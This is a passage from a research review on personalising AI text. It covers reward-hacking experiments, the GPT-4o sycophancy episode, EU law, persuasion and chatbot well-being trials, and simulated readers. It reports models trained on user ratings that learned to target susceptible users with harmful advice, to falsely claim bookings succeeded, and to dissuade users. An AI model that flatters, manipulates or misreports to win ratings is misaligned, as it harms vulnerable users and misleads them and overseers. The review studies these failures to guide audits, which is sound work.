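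- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- a written set of principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with everything above 2 rejected
- the general instruction, but with rejected conversations used as examples of what not to do

The filters often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead. For example, it might ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught much of the harmful behaviour, but the model still learned it from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

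Reading the model's reasoning didn't reliably expose the problem either. Williams and colleagues asked a model trained with users of whom 10% were susceptible to reason privately before answering, and it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers.

The experiments show that training can teach a model to find and exploit a susceptible minority when ratings reward this. They don't show how many real users would give such ratings. The researchers wrote the rules that made some users susceptible and linked susceptibility to cues in those users' backgrounds. They also chose settings in which they expected problems, and acknowledge that the risky-choice setting is unrealistic. They argue that a small minority is enough for this exploitation to occur. The 2% result supports this for therapy-style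 conversations, but in the other settings every user was susceptible.

Evidence from real people is more limited. A study by Wen and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues, found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. With users, it can also exploit individual weaknesses.

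### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with newer data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. A small group of users tried the model before the launch and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the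 users' reactions.

The episode suggests that user ratings can make a widely used model more sycophantic. But OpenAI describes total ratings and a general change in behaviour, and doesn't report that the model singled out susceptible users. Unlike text C, the update appealed to users on average, so a developer who chose the version with the best average rating would have made the same mistake. OpenAI also found that memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

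In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and offer more personalisation. OpenAI therefore planned to change the outcome it measured and did not try to avoid differences between users.

### Models that know a reader's group or profile

Two studies from 2026 examined models adapted to groups or given information about individual readers. Neither trained a model on individual users' ratings, so they don't directly test the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

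Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, adapted four small open models to 13 American demographic groups, such as Democrats, women and people with low incomes. They used direct preference optimisation to train each model to prefer a reply arguing for the group's most common survey answer over one arguing for another answer. Groups within the same category, such as income, had equal amounts of training data.

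The models then matched every group's most common answers more often on new questions. But the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups widened in all five categories. The increase was statistically clear for politics, gender and marital status, but not for education or income. Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more, so that gap roughly doubled. Women started behind men, gained about three times as much and overtook them. Zhao and colleagues don't treat unequal gains as unfair in themselves, because some groups' answers may be further from the original model's or less consistent.

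The effect on sycophancy was mixed. One test used Reddit posts by people the community had judged to be in the wrong. Models adapted to Democrats generally affirmed these people more than the original models did, and models adapted to Republicans affirmed them less. But the models adapted to Democrats were also less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenged it. Zhao and colleagues point out that a change in affirmation may reflect the group's views about the situation, not a greater tendency to please the user. They trained each model only once, so some differences could be due to chance.

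This is weak evidence that adapting a model to a group makes it more sycophantic overall, but better evidence for checking several behaviours separately in each group. In 9 of the 52 models trained with direct preference optimisation, at least one of seven sycophancy measures shifted by more than a standard deviation while their average barely changed.

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine existing models a profile of an invented user before asking for a response. The profile described characteristics such as age, education and personality. Another model compared each response with one written without a profile. The table shows how often the personalised response displayed more of each behaviour, where 50% means no difference.

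| Behaviour | Personal advice | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedging or deference | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% |

Personalised advice was more sympathetic but more likely to challenge how users described their problems. In debates, by contrast, personalised responses were more open to the user's position in 70.4% of comparisons. The models were also more open to the positions of invented users whose profiles suggested they wanted validation, so even models not trained for this experiment adjust somewhat to the reader.

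Kelley and Riedl suggest that personalisation makes a model more independent when it acts as an adviser and more accommodating when it acts as a peer. But the advice questions and debates also differed in subject and format, so the comparison can't show that the role caused the difference. In ten-round debates with one model, a profile alone didn't make the model abandon its position significantly more often, but it did so more often when the other side based its objections on invented personal experiences. A similar pattern appeared when simulated users argued for something they wanted now over their own long-term goal.

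### The legal limit in the European Union

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. *Recital 29*, which explains the ban, gives people living in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples. The ban covers systems whose aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can build up over time, and the provider need not have intended it. The recital exempts lawful medical treatment and common, legitimate commercial practices such as lawful advertising.

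A chatbot that learned to steer older users into financially ruinous choices could break Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act even if its developer wanted only high ratings. It is less clear whether Article 5(1)(b) would cover a model that exploited gullible or lonely adults of any age, because the provision doesn't list those traits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, Article 5(1)(a) separately covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Unplanned behaviour that emerged from training might be hard to classify as purposeful.

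The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action.

The law doesn't forbid tailoring or prescribe a training objective. A developer who wants to know whether a model harms older people has to measure its effects on older people. This is a strong reason to estimate conditional effects, even if training doesn't use them.

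### Measuring differences without training on them

A developer can keep differences between readers out of the objective by changing who rates the texts. Hiding a reader's age or profile isn't enough, because the conversation itself may reveal them. If the reader who receives a text also rates it, the expected reward for writing text t for readers with covariates x is μ(t, x). If a random reader rates it instead, the expected reward is μ(t), the average over all readers. Text C then earns −1.6 points even when the model writes it for someone in S, and the best policy gives everyone A. Paid annotation works roughly like this, provided the annotators don't rate responses to their own prompts.

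With this protection, readers in S get A instead of B. If their ratings reflect a real benefit, the developer gives up the 3-point gain from tailoring.

The developer can still use conditional effects to audit the model. Suppose an audit compares the policy that gives A to M and C to S with one that gives S text B instead. If later well-being has a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting the 8-point harm takes about 306 readers from S. Since S makes up 20% of readers, a trial that recruits from all readers needs about 1,530 people to include that many. Detecting the average harm across all readers, which is only 1.6 points, would take about 7,660. If S made up 2% of readers, the trial would need about 15,300 people to detect the harm in S and about 766,000 to detect the average harm. An auditor who can identify members of S and recruit them directly needs only 306 people in either case.

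An audit loses some of its value if developers use the results to train the model. The filter in the booking experiment worked as an audit built into training, and the model learned a behaviour that the filter often missed. Repeatedly adjusting a model until it passes the same audit creates a similar problem more slowly. Developers can reduce this risk by checking the final model with readers and outcomes they haven't used before.

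### Whether a better outcome would solve the problem

Supporters of tailoring can reply that the problem with text C comes from the ratings, not from tailoring. If the developer had optimised for later well-being, the policy would not have given C to group S.

This is right in the example. Suppose a trial measures later well-being in 100 readers of B and 100 of C, all from group S. C's true effect is 8 points worse than B's, and the difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a developer who counts only well-being has about a 1% chance of choosing C. If the developer instead adds ratings and well-being with equal weight, C's true total is 12 − 8 = 4 points and B's is 5. Even if the ratings are exact, the developer then chooses C about 39% of the time because of noise in the well-being data.

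Developers can collect ratings with almost no effort, but measuring later well-being takes time and follow-up. A developer who switches to measuring well-being will therefore have much less data for each kind of reader. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than immediate ratings, but satisfied users can still hold false beliefs or depend too much on a chatbot.

Tailoring also gives a model more ways to score well through errors in the outcome measure. In the earlier example of ten equally good texts and 20 equally large groups, imagine that ratings misstate each text's benefit, with errors that are independent between groups and have a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-rated text in each group will be overrated by about 7.7 points on average. The text with the best overall rating will be overrated by only about 1.7 points, because the errors partly cancel across groups. Held-out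 evaluation doesn't catch this, because new readers' ratings contain the same errors.

Averaging readers' ratings doesn't cancel their errors if nearly everyone overrates the same thing. The GPT-4o update seems closer to this case, and averaging would not have prevented it. The argument against tailoring is therefore strongest when a few readers reward something that harms them and most readers dislike it, as with text C.

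Supporters of tailoring can also argue that a model can't protect vulnerable readers if it ignores their vulnerability. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may need a different answer to a question about dieting than most people do. Kelley and Riedl's results for advice give this argument some support, since the models challenged users' assumptions more when given a profile of the user.

A model can use information about a reader without training on that reader's ratings. Annotators could see the same information and judge which answer would be safest for the person described. The model would then learn, for example, to give careful dieting advice to someone who mentions an eating disorder, without being rewarded for whatever that person likes. Annotators may misjudge what helps someone else, so the developer would still have to measure how such readers fare afterwards.

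## How much effects differ between readers in trials

The arguments for tailoring text and for protecting groups both depend on effects differing a good deal between readers. The hypothetical Text A adds 10 points in group M and takes 10 from group S. If a real text's effects on the two groups were only a point or two apart, a developer could give everyone the text with the best average and lose very little, and no group would need much protection. The text could still seriously harm a few vulnerable readers without changing the average of any group large enough to study.

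Many of the relevant trials are about persuasion. Most of those compare text tailored to the reader with something else, and that comparison is easy to over-interpret.

### What a trial of tailored text measures

A trial of tailored against generic text measures the gain from one way of tailoring, which can be zero even when effects vary a lot between readers. Suppose a language model tailors one text to group M and another to group S, but does it badly, and each text adds only 6 points for its intended readers. A generic text that adds 6 points for everyone would do just as well. The effects of text A on the two groups would still differ by 20 points, but the trial would miss this because nobody in it read text A.

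The same trial can also show a gain when effects don't vary between readers, because a model given a description of its reader may write more concretely, and concrete writing may help everyone equally.

A trial can separate these cases by adding an arm in which readers get a text tailored to somebody else. Suppose M and S are equally large, and A is the text for M and B the text for S. Readers who get their own group's text gain (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 points on average, while readers who get the other group's text average (5 − 10)/2 = −2.5, a gap of 10 points. Switching from B to A helps readers in M by 5 points and harms readers in S by 15, a difference of 20, or twice the gap. The same relation holds for any two texts and two equal groups. Both arms contain the same texts, so any improvement that helps everyone equally cancels out.

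### Charity appeals written for the wrong donor

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, included such an arm in two experiments on charity appeals, with 658 and 642 people in the United States. They sorted participants into 24 profiles by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant read six short social media posts for six cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

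Two of the posts were generic, two addressed the participant's own profile and two addressed the opposite one. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man also saw posts written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. GPT-4.5 wrote one post in each pair and a person wrote the other. The table shows results from the second experiment.

| Outcome | Own profile | Generic | Opposite profile |
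|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given to each post | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness rating of GPT-4.5's posts (1–7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Persuasiveness rating of human posts (1–7) | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |

Participants gave significantly more to posts written for their own profile than to generic posts or posts for the opposite profile. However, GPT-4.5's tailored posts were rated no higher than its generic ones, and its mismatched posts were rated about 0.4 points lower. In the first experiment, tailored posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones, but posts for the opposite profile raised less than tailored posts.

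These differences are small. The 2.7-point gap between matched and mismatched posts implies that the effect of writing for one profile instead of its opposite differed by about 5.4% of the bonus between the two kinds of reader, or roughly half a cent. (This treats opposite profiles as equally common.)

All six posts also competed for the same ten cents, so a matched post could gain by taking money from the others. The experiments therefore can't show whether tailoring every appeal would raise total donations. They also had only about 27 people per profile, too few to show which kinds of reader respond most to tailoring.

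### Whether political groups move in parallel

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that political information moves different groups in the same direction and by similar amounts. Suppose support for a policy averages 70 points among left-leaning readers and 30 among right-leaning readers, and an article raises both by 4. The article had the same effect on both groups, though they remain 40 points apart. Large differences of opinion in a survey are therefore not evidence that effects differ.

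If every text persuaded all groups equally, the same text would be the most persuasive for every group, so tailoring would gain nothing. The effect in the worst-off group would also equal the average. But group averages can hide differences within each group, and an article might shift two groups' opinions equally while informing one and confusing the other.

Tappin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, tested a set of messages and then showed people the message that had worked best for others like them. These targeted messages were more persuasive than untargeted ones, but mainly on one of the two policies tested. Using more than one characteristic to choose the message brought no further gain. Effects therefore differed somewhat between readers, but the differences that the researchers could exploit were fairly simple.

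The largest study of chatbots supports this. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. They conclude that AI's persuasive power is likely to come more from these methods than from personalisation. The same methods also made the models' claims less accurate, so people who changed their minds more were not necessarily better informed.

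Smaller or older studies mostly agree. According to Caffier and colleagues, Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from personalised messages in 2024. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which GPT-3 messages changed attitudes, but personalised messages did only slightly better than a well-written generic one.

### Comparisons with human persuaders

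The best-known evidence for tailoring is a 2025 trial by Salvi and colleagues of debates with GPT-4. Meguellati and colleagues report that when GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in about two-thirds of trials. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the trial as showing that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2% over a persuader without personal data. But that figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters, so it combines GPT-4's advantage over a person with the advantage of having the data.

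Isolating the value of the data would require subtracting GPT-4's lead over people when the data was unavailable from its lead when the data was available. Each of those comparisons included about 300 people, and the difference between the two leads is less precise than either lead.

Recent trials comparing AI with professionals have the same limitation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from June 2026, tested 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5). Canvassers can also adapt to the person they are talking to, so the AI's lead doesn't show how much adapting helps.

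*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI with human persuaders from seven studies and found no significant difference overall. It estimated that about 76% of the variation in results was not due to sampling error. This heterogeneity is variation between studies, which used different models, topics and formats, and it could be just as large if every reader within a study responded identically. Only one of the 12 comparisons gave the model personal data.

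### Why the persuasion results disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compare tailored text with different things. Caffier and colleagues mention a preprint by White and colleagues in which personalised conversations with a chatbot raised more money for charity than non-personalised conversations on an unrelated topic. The topic alone could explain that difference. It is much harder for tailored text to outperform a good generic text about the same subject, because the generic text may already contain the argument that each kind of reader finds convincing.

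Tailored and generic messages are also harder to separate in conversations, because a chatbot with no profile of someone can ask about their views and adapt its next message. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) relates the tactics in each conversation to how far people's attitudes moved. Attitudes moved about 0.08 further when the model tailored its messages, compared with 0.12 when it built rapport and 0.38 when it made a call to action. These are correlations, and people who were already open to persuasion may have given the model more information it could use.

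Tailoring also varies in quality. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 ways of generating replies to toxic Reddit comments. Crowdworkers rated replies based on the conversation and the user's past comments as more persuasive than generic ones, but several other kinds of tailoring made the replies worse. The crowdworkers had not written the toxic comments themselves. The paper also cites a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which contextualised replies could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

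Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect from physiological data in *Sensed but Not Told*. A chatbot in a virtual reality headset argued against the opinions of 24 people, sometimes with secret access to their heart rate and pupil size. Its average persuasiveness rating rose from 2.33 to 3.75 on a seven-point scale when it had access. However, it was then also instructed to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and it asked fewer questions. Either change might have made it more persuasive to anyone. Giving it the same instructions but another participant's signals would have shown whether it mattered that the signals were the person's own.

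Some of the apparent disagreement may be due to chance. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, the advantage of tailored over generic posts was 0.12 in standardised units, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.21. If the true advantage is around 0.12, repeat experiments of the same size will fairly often show no statistically significant advantage.

The persuasion trials suggest that tailoring text to demographic profiles usually makes it little more persuasive than good generic text. They are weaker evidence that effects barely vary between readers, because few of them gave readers text tailored to a different profile and most tested only one way of tailoring.

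### Choosing help for a million students

The largest test of personalised teaching used a free online tutoring system for school science, run by the non-profit CK-12. The test doesn't depend on how well a model tailors its writing. When a student answers a question wrongly, the system shows one piece of help, such as a hint, an explanatory paragraph or some definitions, and the student tries again. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from a period when the system chose the help at random.

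In all six courses of a live trial with over 166,000 practice sessions, showing everyone the piece of help that worked best on average for each question did better than choosing one at random. In biology, it raised the share of correct second attempts from 58.5% to 68.3%, and the share of successful practice sessions from 67.6% to 71.2%.

They then tested whether the effect of each of 7,548 pieces of help differed between students, using 20 covariates that included the student's estimated ability, response times and past results. For each piece, they asked whether giving it only to the students predicted to benefit would beat giving everyone the help that was best overall. They answered this from the existing data, without running a new live trial.

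| Outcome | Questions where the average effects of different help varied | Help whose effect varied with student ability | Help where personalising did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct second attempt | 70.5% | 0.9% | 3 of 7,548 |
| Estimated ability at the end of the session | 11.0% | 8.0% | 1 of 7,548 |
| Successful practice session | 10.9% | 0.0% | 0 of 7,548 |

Personalising also brought no significant improvement on a combined score of second attempts and ability.

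The result for second attempts is the most informative because the researchers had enough data to distinguish the average effects of different kinds of help on most questions. Even so, personalising the help did significantly better in only three cases. On these questions, the help that was best on average seems to have been close to the best for nearly everyone.

The result for successful sessions is much less informative. In biology, the best and worst help for a question differed by about 4 percentage points on this outcome, compared with 23 points for second attempts. Reliably detecting the smaller gap takes about 750 students per piece of help, compared with about 65 for the larger one, and the researchers had hundreds. Differences between students would be even harder to detect.

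The middle row shows that effects can vary without giving any reason to tailor. The effect of help on final ability varied most often with how far into the session a student was. Schmucker and colleagues suggest this is because fewer answers are left late in a session to change the ability estimate. That would reduce the measured effect of any help given late, so it isn't a reason to give different help. They also cite a study by Ruan and colleagues in which an optimised teaching policy helped students with low pre-test scores the most, but giving everyone that policy could still be best.

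The result may not apply to all teaching. Most of the questions tested recall, and Schmucker and colleagues think effects might vary more where questions require deep understanding. Experts wrote the help for students in general, so the trial couldn't measure how much struggling readers would gain from explanations written for them. A language model could write such explanations cheaply, and a trial of them might find larger differences between readers.

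### Chatbots and well-being

People who object to tailoring mostly worry about effects that a quiz or attitude survey won't show, such as loneliness or dependence on a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

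Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can compare one kind of chatbot use with another, but it can't show whether chatbots make people lonelier. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that the season or a holiday could explain this.

Both voice groups reported less loneliness and less emotional dependence than the text group, after the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. But the kind of chatbot affected how long people used it, from 4.4 minutes a day for text to 6.2 for the engaging voice. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can bias a comparison, even in a randomised trial.

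Heavier users were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, but this is only a correlation because the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use. Chatbot use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it more.

The same problem affects most of the trial's results about different kinds of people. Participants with a stronger tendency towards emotional attachment were lonelier at the end, even after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start. The trial had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so we can't tell whether these participants would have been lonelier anyway. Fang and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory and say that further controlled studies are needed to establish causation.

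They also examined whether the effect of the assigned condition depended on a participant's starting state, which is closer to a conditional effect. For example, non-personal conversations were associated with more problematic use among people whose initial scores for it were already high. But they measured "initial" problematic use and dependence after participants had used the chatbot for a week. By then the assigned condition could already have affected the scores, so the scores aren't true covariates.

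In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for ten minutes a day for three weeks. They analysed the 155 who finished and found no significant differences between the groups in loneliness, social health or reported effects on relationships. The chatbot users did report a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

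Guingrich and Graziano then divided the 78 chatbot users into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a group of the other 47, based on mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism and social health. The vulnerable users did not report a significantly larger impact on their social lives than the others (p = 0.40). This isn't evidence that Replika is harmless to vulnerable people.

The comparison doesn't test that, because it was between two kinds of chatbot user. An estimate of harm would compare vulnerable chatbot users with vulnerable people who played word games. The outcome was how large an impact people thought the chatbot had, and the score didn't distinguish helpful impacts from harmful ones. With groups of 31 and 47 people, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 standard deviations or more.

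People's own reports of how a chatbot affects them may not be a good guide. Users who saw Replika as more humanlike reported more positive effects on their social lives, but their scores on a separate social health scale were not significantly different. A developer relying on such reports could conclude that a chatbot was helping people whose social lives hadn't changed.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues with 149 people. Those asked to use a chatbot for social and emotional conversations became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. The comparison group could use AI as usual, so this trial also compared different amounts and kinds of use.

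None of these trials was large enough to rule out serious harm in a small group. If 5% of Fang and colleagues' participants were especially vulnerable, there would be about 49, or 16 for each of the three kinds of chatbot. A comparison between two groups of 16 can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. Adjusting for starting scores could reduce this to about half a standard deviation if those scores explained three quarters of the variance, but that would still be a large effect for a few minutes of conversation a day. If only 2% were susceptible, the same share as the users a model learned to target in Williams and colleagues' simulations, there would be six or seven for each kind of chatbot.

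Fang and colleagues also published their results in March 2025, before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Their trial doesn't show how people respond to a chatbot trained to please them individually.

### A trial that could settle the question

For teaching, researchers could answer most of the open questions with a single trial. They would first record readers' covariates and choose 28 unrelated topics. For each topic, a language model would write several generic explanations and several for each of a few kinds of reader. An existing explanation would be the control. Keeping the set of texts small would let hundreds of people read each one.

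Each participant would then read one text on every topic:

- the control text on seven topics
- a generic explanation on seven
- an explanation for their own kind of reader on seven
- an explanation for another kind of reader on seven

Researchers would randomly assign topics to types of text. Participants would rate each text immediately and take a test on it a few weeks later. The researchers would use data from half the participants to choose the best generic explanation and the best explanation for each kind of reader, and data from the other half to measure the results.

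Comparing matched with mismatched explanations would show how much effects differ between readers, and comparing matched with generic ones would show how much tailoring helps. Comparing generic explanations with the control text within each group would show whether any group needs protection. The ratings would show whether readers prefer the texts that teach them most.

Repeating the comparison across topics would also show whether the same readers keep losing out, which covariates can't show. The researchers could estimate each reader's average gain from generic explanations on half the topics, then on the other half. If the two estimates were unrelated, a reader who lost out on some topics would be no more likely than anyone else to lose out on the rest, and losses would tend to even out. If the same people lost out in both halves, that would support protecting them, even if they had no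 recorded characteristic in common. This assumes that reading about one topic doesn't affect learning about another.

Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and half the variance comes from stable differences between readers. The trial would then need about 700 people in the second half of the sample to detect a 1-point advantage for matched over generic explanations, or somewhat more if that advantage varied a lot between readers. If each person read about only one topic, the trial would need about 39,200 people across the four types of text for the same precision.

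Trials of well-being need a different design, because a month with one chatbot could affect how someone responds to the next. Researchers would have to assign each person to one chatbot or to none, and follow up people who dropped out, since people harmed by the chatbot might be the most likely to leave. They would also need to recruit vulnerable people deliberately, because detecting a harm of 0.2 standard deviations in this group takes about 784 of them, with half assigned to no chatbot.

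## Whether simulated readers can stand in for real ones

Even a trial with 28 topics covers only a few texts and a few kinds of reader. Training a model on conditional effects requires an estimate of how each text it might write would affect each kind of reader who might receive it. Developers therefore need predictions, and the cheapest way to get them is to prompt a language model to respond as a particular reader would.

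### How a simulated trial works

The researcher gives the model a profile, such as "a 39-year-old man living in the US" with a stated education and political orientation. The researcher then shows the model one of the texts and asks for the outcome being measured, such as an attitude on a scale from 0 to 100. After repeating this with many profiles, the researcher compares the average answers for each text, as in an ordinary trial.

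A language model simulating a reader can respond to each of two texts without having seen the other, whereas a real trial can't observe both potential outcomes for the same person. The difference between the simulated responses is an effect on the model's output, which may or may not resemble the effect on a person.

### Simulated outcomes as surrogates

Medical researchers sometimes use a quick measurement, such as tumour size, as a surrogate for a slower one, such as survival. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, apply the same theory to simulated people. (An A/B test is a randomised trial of two versions of something.)

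Their method needs a sample of real readers with both a human outcome, Y, and a simulated one, Y*. From this sample the researcher estimates a calibration function, c(x, y*), which is the average human outcome among readers with covariates x and simulated outcome y*. The researcher then simulates a new trial and calculates

effect = average of c(x, Y*) under text A − average of c(x, Y*) under the control text

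Simulated readers don't have to score the same as real ones to help estimate how a text affects real readers. Suppose human quiz scores have averaged 30 plus half the simulated score. If text A raises the simulated average from 60 to 72, the estimated human average rises from 60 to 66, an effect of 6 points.

The estimate is correct under two conditions. The first, *surrogacy*, means that among readers with the same covariates and the same simulated outcome, the human outcome doesn't depend on which text they saw. Suppose a joke in text A keeps people reading and adds 4 points to their scores. A language model processes every word with or without the joke, so the simulated scores won't reflect its effect, and a calibration based on texts without jokes will miss the 4 points.

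*Comparability* means that simulated and human outcomes are related in the same way in the new trial as in the calibration sample. The calibration sample must also contain readers and simulated outcomes similar to those in the new trial. A calibration based on science lessons might convert 12 simulated points into 6 human points, when the correct figure for financial advice is 2. In simulations by Persson and colleagues, the bias grew in proportion to how far either requirement was violated.

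Their theorem concerns average effects, but its proof first establishes the result for readers with given covariates. The same conditions therefore identify conditional effects, provided the calibration is right for each kind of reader. Suppose text A adds 8 points for simulated readers in both M and S. A calibration that ignores group would scale this down to 6, which is the correct average, but would predict a 6-point gain for readers in S, who actually lose 10.

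### A test on real headlines

Persson and colleagues tried the method on data from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. In 417 of these tests, one headline was a question and the other wasn't. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to predict each headline's click rate ten times and averaged the answers.

| Estimate | Effect of a question on the click rate (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
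|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

Persson and colleagues conclude that the last two calibrations close the gap, because the remaining difference isn't statistically significant. This is generous, since both still miss about a third of the effect and are less precise than the raw predictions. The test also provides no evidence about differences between readers, because the prompt was about a "typical" user.

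Averaging matters because language models give varying answers, and this noise pulls the calibrated effect towards zero. Under a linear calibration, the estimate shrinks by the factor

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / number of answers)

If the noise variance is four times the signal variance, one answer per reader recovers 20% of the effect and ten answers recover 71%. Collecting more answers doesn't correct an error that all of them share.

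Researchers can test surrogacy on past trials by checking whether calibrated predictions match the average human outcome under each text. A mismatch is evidence against surrogacy or the fitted calibration, but passing this test doesn't show that surrogacy holds for a new text. Persson and colleagues derive a limit on how much error poor overlap between the samples can cause. When they compared early and late Upworthy tests, the limit was 3.3, which is uninformative because two effects on a click rate can't differ by more than 2.

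### Realistic answers with inaccurate effects

Without a trial for comparison, researchers often check whether simulated answers look like human ones, but answers can look similar and still give the wrong effect. Suppose people average 50 after the control text and 56 after text A. One simulation gives 40 and 46, and another gives 52 and 51. The second is closer to the human average for both texts, but only the first shows the 6-point rise.

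*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested this on an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Participants received one of 11 climate interventions or none. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and the number of trees people had planted by doing a task. Three small language models simulated every participant, and Li and Ji compared the models with two regressions fitted to human data. Errors are in points on a 0–100 scale.

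| Method | Average error in a person's answer | Average error in the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Regressions | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |

The language models predicted answers almost as well as the regressions, but their errors in the effects were about twice as large.

Li and Ji then looked for better prompts using only the control group, since someone planning a new study has no measured effects to check against. The prompt that produced the most accurate answers included the responses of six similar participants, but it made the estimated effects worse in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of tree planting, the error in the estimated effect rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt, which led the model from a person's values to their beliefs and actions, improved the estimated effects in eight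 of the nine combinations, but choosing the prompt with the most accurate answers would have ruled it out.

Across countries, accuracy on answers and accuracy on effects were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.10. This is weaker evidence than the result for prompts, because each country had only about 80 people per condition on average. The estimates of the human effects were therefore imprecise too, which would hide part of any real relationship.

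The models also linked attitudes to behaviour too closely. The correlation between belief and tree planting was 0.11 among real people and 0.39 in one model's basic simulation. When the researchers reversed an intervention's argument, predicted attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but predicted tree planting showed no consistent pattern. Later well-being may be similarly hard to predict from what a text appears to argue.

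Better prompts made simulated answers more realistic mainly in richer countries, but improvements in the accuracy of the estimated effects didn't follow that pattern. So a developer who makes simulations equally realistic for every group can't assume the predicted effects are equally accurate. Li and Ji studied only climate interventions. Larger or specially trained models might do better.

### How many real readers a prediction is worth

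In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) express a language model's accuracy as an amount of human data. They train an ordinary machine-learning algorithm on more and more real observations until its average error is no larger than the language model's. The number of observations this takes is the *equivalent sample size*.

GPT-4 predicted facts about people in an American household survey. The table shows the lowest equivalent sample size consistent with the data at 95% confidence.

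| Outcome | Compared with penalised regression | Compared with a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | 676 | 590 |
| Drinks alcohol | 59 | 41 |
| Hourly wage | 20 | 17 |
| Smokes | 1 | 1 |

A model can therefore be worth hundreds of observations for one question and possibly no more than one for another about the same people.

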